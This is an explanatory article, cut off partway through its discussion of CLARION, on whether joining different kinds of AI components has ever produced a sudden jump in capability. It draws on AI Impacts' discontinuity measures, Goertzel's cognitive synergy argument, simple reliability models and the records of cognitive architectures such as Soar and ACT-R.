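# Has joining different kinds of AI components ever produced a sudden jump in capability?

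## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually consist of several parts, which can work on very different principles. A game-playing program may combine a neural network with a search procedure, and a chatbot may combine a language model with a calculator, a web browser and a file of notes. Some writers on AI expect such systems to perform poorly until their parts work together, and then to get much better in a short time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls the mutual help this would require "cognitive synergy". It is hard to tell from the historical record whether this has ever happened without first deciding what counts as joining parts and how large a gain has to be to count as sudden.

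### The parts and the ways of joining them

A neural component learns its behaviour from data and stores the result as numerical weights. Phone dictation, for example, uses a network trained on many recordings with known transcripts. A training procedure adjusted the weights until the output mostly matched the transcripts, so engineers did not have to write rules for how each word sounds in every accent. A symbolic component manipulates explicit symbols by stated rules. A car's route planner does this when it stores the map as a list of junctions and roads, each road with a travel time, and searches for the route with the smallest total. A person could check every step by hand. Logic engines, code interpreters and proof checkers are also symbolic.

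Combining symbolic and learned systems is attractive because they fail in different places. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, gives the usual contrast: engineers can verify a symbolic system against its own rules, but it is brittle in situations the rules don't anticipate, while learned systems adapt to messy data but don't reliably obey hard rules. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, the computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri says that money leaving one bank account must always turn up in another, and he wants that guarantee to hold even if the bank's software contains neural networks. But Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, says in the same article that deep learning systems should learn to reason without any specific mechanism for manipulating symbols.

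In a hybrid system, neural and symbolic components, or other unlike parts, work on the same task. Systems that combine neural and symbolic components are usually called "neurosymbolic." Often one part simply calls the other. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a search procedure that calls neural networks for guidance, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) classes it as a neural subroutine inside a symbolic problem solver. A neural component can also call a symbolic one. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) lists systems in which a language model translates a problem into formal notation for a solver.

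One part can also check the other. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes symbolic checks that run before, after or alongside the neural model. A check beforehand lets through only inputs that meet the constraints. A check afterwards might compare each date and amount in a generated summary with the original record.

The parts can also work without direct contact by writing to a shared memory, traditionally called a blackboard. *ARIADNE* (2026) describes how the blackboard accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results that every part can build on. In the language-model version from *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a critic agent points out errors in the posted messages, another agent looks for contradictions, and a control unit chooses which agent acts next based on what is on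 the board.

There are other classification schemes, and none is standard. Henry Kautz's has six types, ending with full integration of neural and symbolic systems. Kautz thought no existing system had reached that level. In the ACM article, Asim Munawar of IBM calls separate neural and symbolic systems that communicate "not the right approach" and prefers a design with no boundary between the two. Such a design would make evidence harder to gather, because neither part could be removed separately. With today's language models, the boundaries are fairly clear. The components are joined mostly by a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies tools, memory, repeated calls and checks.

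### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, calls sudden progress in any technology a discontinuity. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-like breadth) defines this as a single advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, the group finds a 2007 jump in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of past progress.

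The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the available game points. The top program's rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. By the end of 2008 the top rating was 3238. That one-year gain of 303 points equals about 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate.

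AI Impacts' later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), dates the same jump to 2008 and puts its size at four years. The arithmetic fits if one subtracts the year that passed between the two ratings, as the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires. Without that rule, a hundred years of no progress followed by the progress expected over those hundred years would look like a sudden jump.

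Deep Rybka 3, released in August 2008, caused only part of the jump. That same year, the association moved to a much faster test computer, after using a 1200 MHz machine for its leading programs since 2001. AI Impacts quotes a 2013 analysis by Katja Grace, one of its researchers, that tries to separate the two causes. Two other rating lists had kept the same hardware and still showed huge jumps when the new Rybka arrived. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the difference between the Swedish jump and the others. Subtracting those 120 points leaves about 183, or a little over three years of progress in one year. This estimate is rough because faster computers had also contributed to the earlier trend.

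Rybka was not a neural hybrid. In *Interview With an American Medallist* (Shahade, 2008), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman explains that Rybka searches through millions of positions and then evaluates them, and that he worked on the evaluation. He was given a file of terms (isolated pawns are bad, a pair of bishops is strong), put a number on each, and added terms he thought were missing. He tested every change by playing the altered program against the unaltered one, typically for 100,000 games at about a second each. Data therefore influenced the numbers, but a person chose the terms and set their weights, and both search and evaluation were symbolic. Earlier versions of Rybka also searched and evaluated, so the two parts were not joined for the first time in 2008. The programmers had better versions of both parts, and the testers had a better computer.

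The lead did not last, either. By the end of 2013 the top rating had risen only to 3241, slightly below what a gain of 57 points a year from 2007 would have produced.

### Starting from zero, and how rare large jumps are

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress doesn't work for anything that starts at zero. The first Xootr scooter took the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, and since there had been no earlier progress, the jump was worth infinitely many years. The same is true of every new product. AI Impacts therefore deals with such cases separately. It also doubts that important jumps would appear only in these cases, because if a new kind of AI could transform the economy, something people had measured before, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too. AI research offers many chances to mistake a jump from zero for a large advance. The first program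 to solve any problem on a very hard test has made an infinite jump on that test, but judging whether much has changed requires a broader measure with a record of earlier progress.

For measures that do have a history, AI Impacts' completed survey is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. They counted a jump as large if it equalled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. They found 63 events that produced jumps of ten years or more, but only ten that produced a large and robust one. The first nuclear weapons equalled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable equalled 2,085 years of progress in the speed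 of sending a short message.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust jump. This share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. They offer their frequencies only as a loose upper bound. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, used a rougher count and found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a third of them, or 4 in 50, would survive closer study, and suspects that even this is too high.

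Neither of the survey's two AI cases included a jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. Chess ratings had none between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, also fell short, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. AI tests normally have short histories, which makes ten years a hard standard to meet. Suppose the best score on a test starts at 20% and rises ten points a year. No later jump can equal more than eight years of progress, because only 80 points are left to gain.

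### Fast progress and thresholds

A steep trend is different from a break in a trend. A score that rises 20 points every year is rising fast, but without a discontinuity. The two often occur together. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A new ceramic then raised the record by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Only the initial jump was a discontinuity. To separate the two, AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend after two surprising results in a row, so a third at the same pace is no longer a surprise.

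Steady progress on one measure can also cause a jump on another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were around four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped that year, even though the speed of aeroplanes had not risen unusually. A hybrid system's score could jump in the same way if its task requires every part to reach some minimum standard. The jump would be real, but it would come from ordinary improvement in whichever part reached the standard last.

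### Whether the parts help each other

To tell whether joining the parts did anything, one needs to know what each part does without the other. Call the parts A and B. Write S(AB) for the score with both, S(A) and S(B) for the score with only one of them, and S(neither) for the score with neither. The interaction is what remains of the combined gain after adding up the gains that A and B give alone:

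I = S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither)

In an invented test of arithmetic word problems, a bare program gets 10% right. With a better language model it gets 50%, with a calculator 25%, and with both 75%. The separate gains are 40 and 15 points, so adding them to the original 10% gives 65%. The interaction is 75 − 50 − 25 + 10 = 10 points, so the parts seem to help each other.

The answer changes on a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This scale suits percentages because going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts as a much larger gain than going from 50% to 51%, which barely reduces them.

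| Configuration | Right answers | Right : wrong | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 1 : 9 | −2.20 |
| Better model only | 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| Calculator only | 25% | 1 : 3 | −1.10 |
| Both | 75% | 3 : 1 | 1.10 |

Now I = 1.10 − 0 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0. The better model multiplies the odds by nine, the calculator multiplies them by three, and the two together multiply them by exactly 27. If the full system had scored 70%, the interaction would have been +5 points but −0.25 in log-odds, so even the sign can depend on the scale. Near the top of a test, percentage points mislead in the opposite direction, because two parts that each lift a system from 50% to 80% cannot lift it to 110% together. If neither part helps at all alone and the pair scores much higher, the interaction is positive on any scale. The argument for sudden jumps depends most on this pattern.

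Researchers seldom run all four configurations. More often they run an ablation, which removes one component and measures how far performance falls. In the example, removing the calculator lowers the score by 25 points and removing the better model lowers it by 50, so both parts clearly matter. But a large fall doesn't prove that the parts interact, because a part that added 25 points to any system would produce the same fall as the calculator.

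The formula can also mislead when one component is a tool. A calculator cannot take the test without a program to read the questions, so S(B) and S(neither) are both zero, and the formula reduces to S(AB) − S(A). The calculator's whole contribution then counts as interaction simply because the other two terms are zero. Nor does the formula account for time, so a large interaction may be the result of ten years of gradual tuning.

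### Three questions for every case

A system jump is also different from a frontier jump. A system jump is a large, fast gain in one system's own score, while a frontier jump is a large, fast gain in the best score that any system has reached. If a laboratory connects its system's parts properly and the score goes from 20% to 70% in a month, but a rival's system has been at 72% for a year, that is a system jump but not a frontier jump. System jumps should be much more common, because repairing a badly connected system can recover a lot of lost performance. That gain can look dramatic to the people who built the system.

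Any claim that joining parts produced a sudden jump therefore has to answer three questions:

1. Was the gain large against the earlier trend? This takes several earlier results on the same measure, and a start above zero. Deep Rybka 3 was about four years ahead, which is notable for chess and well short of the survey's ten.
2. Did the gain come from joining the parts, and not from one better part or a faster computer? Scores for the separate parts are the best evidence, and ablations are the usual substitute. Rybka fails here.
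3. Did it move the best result in the field, or only one system's own score? Rybka passes, since the program it overtook at the top of the Swedish list was its own predecessor, Rybka 2.3.1.

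## Arguments that joining parts should, or should not, produce a jump

### Ten components that work only together

Goertzel's argument for a jump grew out of the question of why researchers can't agree on what a half-finished general AI should be able to do (Goertzel and Wigmore 2011, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*). Researchers roughly agree about the finished product, which might, for example, earn a university degree under the same rules as human students. They disagree more about tests for the halfway point. One proposed test is to walk into an unfamiliar American house and make coffee. Some researchers think only a system well on its way to general intelligence could do this, while others expect that someone could write a special-purpose program that passes.

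Goertzel and Wigmore start from the cognitive synergy hypothesis, which holds that human-level AI depends on several components that help one another. In their example, a system with all ten necessary components has human-level ability, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They call this example simplistic. Nobody has a list of ten necessary components, and they expect many different designs could work. Another design might need seven components and do very poorly with five.

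They then add a stronger assumption, which they call "tricky cognitive synergy." They suppose that for any given task, there is some program that is much simpler than six of the ten components and does the task better than those six do together. A component of a synergetic system is harder to build because it has to cope with many other components as well as do its own job. In their own work on OpenCog, a general AI system designed around synergy, they found that fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more effort than preparing a similar process to run alone. If the assumption holds, special-purpose programs will beat the unfinished general system on every test, and the test results will give little idea of how close that system is to completion.

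The post explains why progress is hard to see. In a comment underneath, Goertzel went further and inferred that this progress ends in a jump. He imagined a test of many different tasks, unannounced so that programmers couldn't prepare for them. He predicted that most general AI programs would do very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, and that there would then be "a large jump in their capabilities, followed by steady progress."

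This would be a system jump, but it might not be much of a frontier jump. For example, the unfinished system might score 5% on some task, the best special-purpose program 60% and the finished system 80%. Finishing the system would then raise its own score by 75 points but the best score in the field by only 20. On Goertzel's test of unannounced tasks, special-purpose programs would have a smaller lead over the unfinished system, so the two jumps would be closer in size.

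Synergy doesn't have to produce a sudden jump. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) defines it as a relationship in which cognitive processes help each other when they get stuck, and connects it to how much work different routes to a result take relative to one another. A logic engine that faces millions of possible next steps might use a shortlist drawn from a memory of similar problems. The shortlist would count as help whether it saved 5% of the work or nearly all of it.

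Goertzel and Wigmore also call a property of a system "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of construction, so that a small change in design can have a large effect on behaviour. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had made similar arguments, agreed in a comment but worried more that a small improvement in behaviour may require a "massive and perhaps unfindable" change in the mechanism. A team with a system that nearly works could then adjust its settings for months without improving it, because the better design is very different from theirs. Loosemore expected this problem to be common and proposed staying close to the design of the human brain, where evolution had already found a range of designs in which small changes have small effects. This kind of trickiness would cause long stalls, which need not end in a jump.

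### The same argument for language models and neurosymbolic systems

In 2023 programmers began to build scaffolds such as AutoGPT, which let a language model set its own subgoals, search the web and keep notes. These scaffolds are a natural counterpart to Goertzel's idea. A language model alone is a bit like a person with excellent automatic language skills who can't plan, remember last week or stop to think. A scaffold can add some of what is missing. Executive control keeps track of the goal, checks whether each step worked and tries something else if it didn't. Episodic memory stores records of past events and retrieves the relevant ones. Tools let the program look things up and act.

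These additions should make one another more useful. For example, if the program is booking a train ticket and the website rejects the payment, executive control can identify the payment as the problem. The memory search then returns earlier payment failures instead of every earlier train journey, and those records show which tool solved the problem last time. Suppose better memory alone raises the number of completed tasks by 20% and better control alone raises it by 30%. Together they would raise it by 56% if the gains compound (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), compared with 50% if the gains add.

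Even people who find this case persuasive have good reasons for caution. Calls to the best models are slow and expensive. Some of the additions may fail for deep reasons, and larger models may improve so quickly that the additions matter less. In its first weeks, AutoGPT often got stuck in loops and achieved little of use. The claim that gains compound is also more modest than Goertzel's. The six extra points in the example are a positive interaction, but not a sudden jump.

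For neurosymbolic systems, the claim of a jump seems to have no primary source. Supporters tend to promise other things. Scientific American reports that IBM backs neurosymbolic techniques as a path to AGI, which leaves open whether progress would be smooth. d'Avila Garcez's *AI Risk and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* presents the combination as a response to worries about trust, safety and accountability. A textbook chapter, *AGI Systems*, is closer to Goertzel in treating AGI as mainly a problem of systems integration rather than finding a new algorithm, but engineers can solve an integration problem a little at a time.

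Like LeCun, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), is sceptical. In the Scientific American article, he stands by his "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

### What happens if every part must work

Goertzel and Wigmore give no formula, but the simplest version of their idea can be written as one. Suppose a task needs ten parts, each part works with probability p, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the result. The probability of success is then p to the tenth power. The table compares this with an arrangement in which each working part contributes a tenth of the score, and another in which the parts can substitute for one another, so the system succeeds if any of them works.

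| Each part works | All ten must work | Gains add | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

When a system works only if all ten of its parts work, early improvements to the parts barely raise its success rate. Making every part one percentage point more reliable adds about 0.02 points to the success rate if the parts start at 50%, about four points if they start at 90%, and about nine if they start at 98%.

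This is still not a discontinuity. Suppose that every part improves from 80% to 100% reliability at two points a year. The success rate rises by 3 points in the first year and by a little more each year, up to 18 points in the tenth. That final gain equals only 1.2 years of progress at the ninth year's rate. Extending a straight line through the first five years would give 59% at the end, so anyone who relied on it would be surprised by 100%. The result would be much less surprising to someone who had noticed that the yearly gains kept growing.

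A similar problem arises if whole parts arrive one at a time. Suppose each of the last four parts triples performance, which roughly matches Goertzel and Wigmore's example. Six parts then give about 1% of full performance, seven give 4%, eight give 11%, nine give 33% and ten give 100%. If one part arrives each year, the last adds 67 points and the one before it adds 22, so the final year is worth three years of progress at the previous year's rate, but only one year of progress if the trend is tripling every year. Whether there was a jump therefore depends on how the trend is extrapolated, which AI Impacts leaves to judgement.

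The 11% figure also assumes that the parts fail independently. If all ten fail on the same difficult fifth of the cases, the system succeeds 80% of the time. Real parts may well fail together like this, because an unclear question or a blurred picture causes trouble for all of them.

In the argument about subsystems in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the parts act more like substitutes for one another, although it can sound as if one weak part is holding back the rest. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes how progress could speed up abruptly when an approach that is easy to improve overtakes the ones that had been giving the best results. A comment below the summary describes this as a system whose performance is the maximum of two parts.

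Suppose a specialised part scores 50 and never improves, while a general reasoning part starts at 10 and gains ten points a year. If the system always uses the better part's answer, its score stays at 50 for four years and then rises by ten points a year. The rate of progress changes suddenly, but the score never jumps. The parts also don't help each other, since after six years the general part scores 70 alone and so does the whole system. The interaction is the whole system's score, minus each part's score alone, plus the score with neither part. If the score with neither is zero, the interaction is 70 − 70 − 50 + 0 = −50.

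### The missing gear

The ten-part model does produce a jump if one part goes from broken to working in a single step after the other nine are ready. With nine parts at 99% and one at 10%, the system succeeds 9% of the time. Bringing the last part up to 99% raises that to 90%. If the other nine parts had been at 50%, the same repair would have raised success from 0.02% to 0.2%. The repair multiplies the success rate by about ten in both cases, but people would notice the gain only in the first. It is hard to say whether such a jump comes from one better part or from joining the parts, because the last part improved greatly but most of the visible gain depended on the other nine already working.

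*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page of notes on this debate, distinguishes such a final piece, which can be small, from a "secret sauce," meaning a huge conceptual breakthrough. The page quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI may improve very suddenly, as saying that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, whose brains lack only what other people would have taught them. But it isn't clear from his writings that he expects the missing piece in AI to be small, since elsewhere he mostly emphasizes deep insights into how intelligence works.

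Bostrom also allows that a single key insight could arrive last, when much else is in place. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that one could say this about any project, and that it rarely seems to happen on a large scale.

People sometimes cite differences in human ability as evidence for a small missing gear. The wiki page quotes Wei Dai, an engineer who writes about AI, on the mathematician John von Neumann. Dai argues that von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, and can't have contained separate improvements to lots of modules. He infers that a few design tweaks might produce a comparable improvement in an AI, and that a fairly small project could find them first through luck or slightly more talent.

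AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives an analogy that counts against this inference. A yard is full of rocket cars that look alike, but some go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A hobbyist whose home-made car is slightly slower than the slowest rocket car might expect that, once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the rest. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes about an afternoon to fix, while getting from the first two-mile-an-hour car to a rocket car takes about two centuries.

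Ablations call for the same caution. A finished system may fail without a part even though its builders didn't add that part last. They may have started with a crude version of it and improved the rest of the system around it, so that the system gradually came to depend on it.

Yudkowsky himself points out on the wiki page that evolution can't provide a literal example of a missing gear. A missing gear implies a machine that someone designed to include it. Our ancestors had to function in every generation, so no species spent a million years with nine finished parts that couldn't work until the tenth evolved.

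### Payoff thresholds and where builders put their effort

Steady technical progress can produce a sudden change in something people care about more, as it did when aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic. In the wiki page's AI example, a program with an IQ of 30 might be useless for AI research, while one with an IQ of 35 could automate a particular part of the work. The first project to reach that level might then move further ahead of its rivals.

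AI Impacts replies that people put more effort into an advance when they know it will be valuable. Suppose guns can shoot at 100 metres a second, and a gun that shoots at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that shoots at just under 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to produce the faster gun. It would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers wouldn't see a huge jump in value for money. The group calls this a theoretical argument and isn't sure how well supported it is. Nuclear weapons fit the argument, since they were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

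The argument is about value, though, so it allows sudden changes in technical measures. In the gun example, the speed of the bullet may well jump, because nobody has much reason to sell a gun that fires at 300 metres a second. Test scores in AI are mostly technical measures. A laboratory might spend heavily to join several parts and get a large jump in its score, while the cost of each correct answer hardly falls.

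The reply also works best if people know where the threshold is, and the wiki page raises whether they do as an open question. Manufacturers who didn't know that 500 metres a second was special would make slightly faster guns each year until one turned out to be extraordinarily useful. Builders of a ten-part system may be in the same position, since a part that looks like a minor convenience could turn out to be the one all the others depend on.

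Within a single system, builders usually gain most by improving the weakest part. If a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and nine are 99% reliable while one is 50% reliable, making the weak part one percentage point more reliable adds about 0.9 points to the system's success rate. The same improvement to any other part adds less than half a point. Builders who know this will improve the weak part long before the others are nearly perfect. All ten parts then improve more or less together, so the success rate follows the accelerating but smooth curve of the earlier example.

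Engineers do have to find out which part is weak. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, describes the difficulty in a comment under Goertzel and Wigmore's post. Tests can reliably show that someone with a brain injury has trouble planning, but planning needs several processes at once, so it's very hard to tell which of them the injury has damaged in a particular patient. Goertzel replies that engineers working on AI have an advantage because they can look inside the system, make minor adjustments and see what changes. This helps his project, but it also makes a jump less likely, because people who can locate a fault can usually start fixing it early.

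### Partial systems, and people who fill the gaps

The opposing view is that partial systems are usually useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this view from the economist Robin Hanson, who was arguing for gradual progress by 2008, to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones. Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, but gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

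The general argument against a jump is that if someone can do a thing well next year, someone can usually do it slightly less well a bit sooner. Most technologies combine many small inventions and work passably without some of them. Early handguns were slower to fire than crossbows and much less accurate, but they were worth having long before the rifle because they were easier to use and did more damage.

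People can often supply whatever a machine lacks. AI Impacts uses this point against another argument for jumps, which is that a machine must be good enough at everything before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some things. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so the arrival of self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. Similarly, a system with nine of ten parts may be useful if a person does the tenth job. This doesn't work for every ability. For example, a computer may react much faster than a driver, but the driver can't use that speed while still doing the steering.

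Some inventions have no useful partial version. Half a word processor is of little use, and so is enriched uranium to engineers who can't set off a chain reaction. A slightly worse predecessor may also exist but matter little, for example if investors put serious money into an approach only after an exciting result.

Much depends on how far one weak or missing ability reduces a system's overall capability. An AI might perceive well, understand language, build up knowledge and discover new kinds of action, but be only mediocre at managing its own thinking. Gradualists expect such a system to be fairly capable. People who expect thresholds think it would be far less capable than a system that is good at all five. In the ten-part model, gradualists think that gains roughly add, or that a person can fill in for the weak part, while their opponents think that gains multiply.

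Lacking a single ability could greatly limit an AI if that ability gives access to everything else. Bostrom suggests that a human-level AI might quickly read the whole internet and improve greatly. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* asks why a slightly weaker AI wouldn't have read most of it already while learning to read. Another comment suggests that AI below the human level might be unable to read at all, but says one would then have to explain why reading arrived so suddenly. Language models support the first comment. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of internet text while the models were still poor at reasoning, so by the time they reasoned well there was much less left to gain from reading.

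### All-or-nothing scores

A score can follow the p-to-the-tenth curve even when a system has no separate parts. Suppose a single neural network has to give ten-digit answers and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it answers 11% of the questions correctly. At 99% per digit, it answers 90% correctly. If the test counted correct digits instead, the score would go from 80% to 99%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that scoring like this had made many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger language models.

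A hybrid system's score may rise steeply just because its language model has become slightly more reliable at each step of a long task, so a steep rise doesn't show that the system's parts have started to help one another. To tell which happened, one would want the scores of the separate parts, or at least a test that gives partial credit.

Some all-or-nothing scores, however, can show a real jump. A proof with a false step, for example, isn't a proof. If people need the whole answer, a jump from 11% to 90% is a jump in something that matters. Partial scores are mainly useful for forecasting, because someone who had watched the digits could have seen the change coming. If partial scores jump as well, the scoring method is a much less likely explanation for the jump.

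Goertzel and Wigmore doubt that such partial scores exist for general AI. Goertzel accepts in the comments that people who share an approach can measure progress by its standards. But he thinks it is hard to find a measure based only on what the system can do that would persuade someone who doesn't believe in the design.

### What each view predicts

If the parts must all work together, some integration projects should have had poor results for a long time, then improved soon after the builders connected the last essential part. Each part should achieve little alone, and removing any one from the finished system should destroy most of its performance, or two-thirds of it in the example where each part triples the score. On Goertzel's account, special-purpose programs should also beat the system until it is complete.

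Gradualists should expect scores to rise as each part arrives, people to find uses for the unfinished versions, and rivals to be close behind the leader, because most of the same parts are available to them. If the contributions of ten equal parts add up, removing one lowers the score by a tenth. If parts can substitute for one another, removing one should lower the score very little, and a second part should add less than it would have alone. If gains compound, as people hope they will with memory and tools in language-model scaffolds, scores should rise faster and faster over months or years.

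Poor results from an unfinished project are harder to interpret. Goertzel and Wigmore advise builders not to worry much about them, since two-thirds of an AGI may be of as little use as two-thirds of a brain. They say they aren't trying to avoid tests and would celebrate if someone found a good one. But by their reasoning, outsiders couldn't tell whether a project with ten years of weak results was one part short of success or completely on the wrong track. Evidence for their view has to come from finished projects, and if they are right, at least a few of those should have improved abruptly near the end.

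## The record of cognitive architectures since the 1980s

Cognitive architectures are the closest AI has come to deliberately testing Goertzel's argument. Their designers put several memories, learning mechanisms and a control process into one program because they thought general intelligence needed all of them. A few teams have kept adding parts to the same program for decades. If joining different kinds of parts often produced a jump in capability, these teams should have seen one.

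### One cycle of ACT-R and one of Soar

ACT-R and Soar are the two best-known architectures. ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour and Soar for supporting general AI agents, but their layouts are similar. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes a working memory that holds the current situation and goals, a procedural memory of skills, a declarative memory of facts, and separate modules for perception and movement. These parts run independently and exchange information almost entirely through working memory. In each cycle the program chooses one small action, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour. The shared layout has no module for planning or language, so those abilities have to come from long runs of cycles.

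*SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008) includes an ACT-R rule for adding numbers by counting. To add 2 to 3, the model keeps the goal in one area of working memory, starting with a running total of 3 and a count of 0. Another area holds a fact just retrieved from declarative memory, that 4 comes after 3. The rule matches this combination, so it changes the total to 4 and requests the number after 0. Another rule can then raise the count to 1, and the process repeats until the count reaches 2. If several rules match at once, the choice depends partly on how well and how quickly each has worked before. Every fact has an activation level, which rises with recent and frequent use and determines how quickly and reliably the model can recall it.

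In each cycle, Soar chooses an operator, which is a step the agent can take. In the water jug problem, where an agent has to measure out an exact amount of water with unmarked jugs, one operator might be filling a jug. Some rules propose operators, others compare the proposals, and Soar applies the winner. The shortest solution in *NL2GenSym* (2025), a paper on writing Soar rules with language models, takes five cycles. If the rules can't settle on one operator, Soar creates a substate, in which it uses the same cycle to decide what to do next. The agent might simulate each possible pour and compare the results. Soar can then save its choice as a new rule, so that the agent doesn't get stuck at the same point again.

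Soar has had substates since the 1980s, and they are a rough example of Goertzel's cognitive synergy, so the general idea has been tried for decades.

### What new parts did for Soar

Early Soar had a single long-term memory of rules and learned by saving the results of substates. By the late 2000s, its developers had added four different components. Reinforcement learning adjusts the choice between operators according to reward. Semantic memory holds facts about the world, and episodic memory holds records of the agent's own past. A spatial and visual system supports mental imagery by translating between continuous positions and symbolic statements such as "the cup is left of the plate".

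Each addition does something that rules do badly. For example, a rule runs only from its conditions to its actions, so a rule that gives a country's capital can't be used to find the country from the capital. An agent can look up a fact in semantic memory by any part of it, as *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) points out. The paper also describes an agent that uses the parts together to learn the meanings of words from a human instructor. The spatial system provides basic relations between objects, and semantic memory stores the combinations of these relations that a word refers to. Episodic memory records what happened while the instructor talked the agent through an action, and the agent can later review this record to work out how to carry out the action itself.

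The published claims for these additions are mostly about new abilities. Nuxoll and Laird report in *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory* that episodic memory, combined with Soar's other parts, supports many capabilities that are "difficult to attain without it". If so, removing it should cause a large loss, as we would expect if joining components produces jumps. But any gain looks large when measured from zero, and a programmer might have got the same behaviour from a special-purpose memory.

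Soar's developers also tested two additions together, episodic memory and reinforcement learning. They studied whether reinforcement learning could teach an agent when to search its episodic memory and what to search for. In one experiment they replaced episodic memory with a single bit that the agent could use as a memory, but the agent couldn't learn to use it effectively. A likely reason is that episodic memory records everything automatically, while an agent with a bit has to learn what to store and how to use it at the same time, and neither skill earns any reward without the other. The two additions therefore interacted, since the value of reinforcement learning depended on the kind of memory it was combined with. However, the tasks were small, and the result concerns what an agent can learn and shows no sudden rise in Soar's general ability.

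Adding a component can also create new problems. An agent with episodic memory accumulates episodes as it runs, and searching them can eventually make it too slow to react. *A Multi-Domain Evaluation of Scaling in a General Episodic Memory*, by Derbinsky, Li and Laird, examined this problem in games, mobile robotics, planning and other areas, and found useful applications in a variety of them. A team that adds a memory may have to spend years making it fast enough, so any gain in capability tends to come gradually.

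ACT-R also grew piece by piece. Jilk and colleagues trace it back to a 1973 theory of human memory. Anderson added production rules in 1976 and activation levels in 1983, and the 1993 version gave its memories for facts and for rules a statistical basis. They credit the 1983 addition with bringing the theory closer to results from psychology laboratories. Matching human results is different from being more capable. A model that forgets phone numbers as often as people do is a better model of people than one that remembers them all, but it is worse at recalling phone numbers. Much of ACT-R's record measures fit to human data, so it can't show a jump in capability, even if that fit improved suddenly.

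### CLARION's two levels, apart and together

CLARION, an architecture developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, provides a more direct test because Sun and colleagues ran its neural and symbolic levels both separately and together. The bottom level is a neural network that learns by trial and reward. It estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The top level consists of if-then rules, which CLARION extracts from the bottom level's successes. If turning left worked, CLARION may write a rule to turn left whenever the sensor readings are the same. Some versions later widen the rules that keep working and narrow or delete the others.

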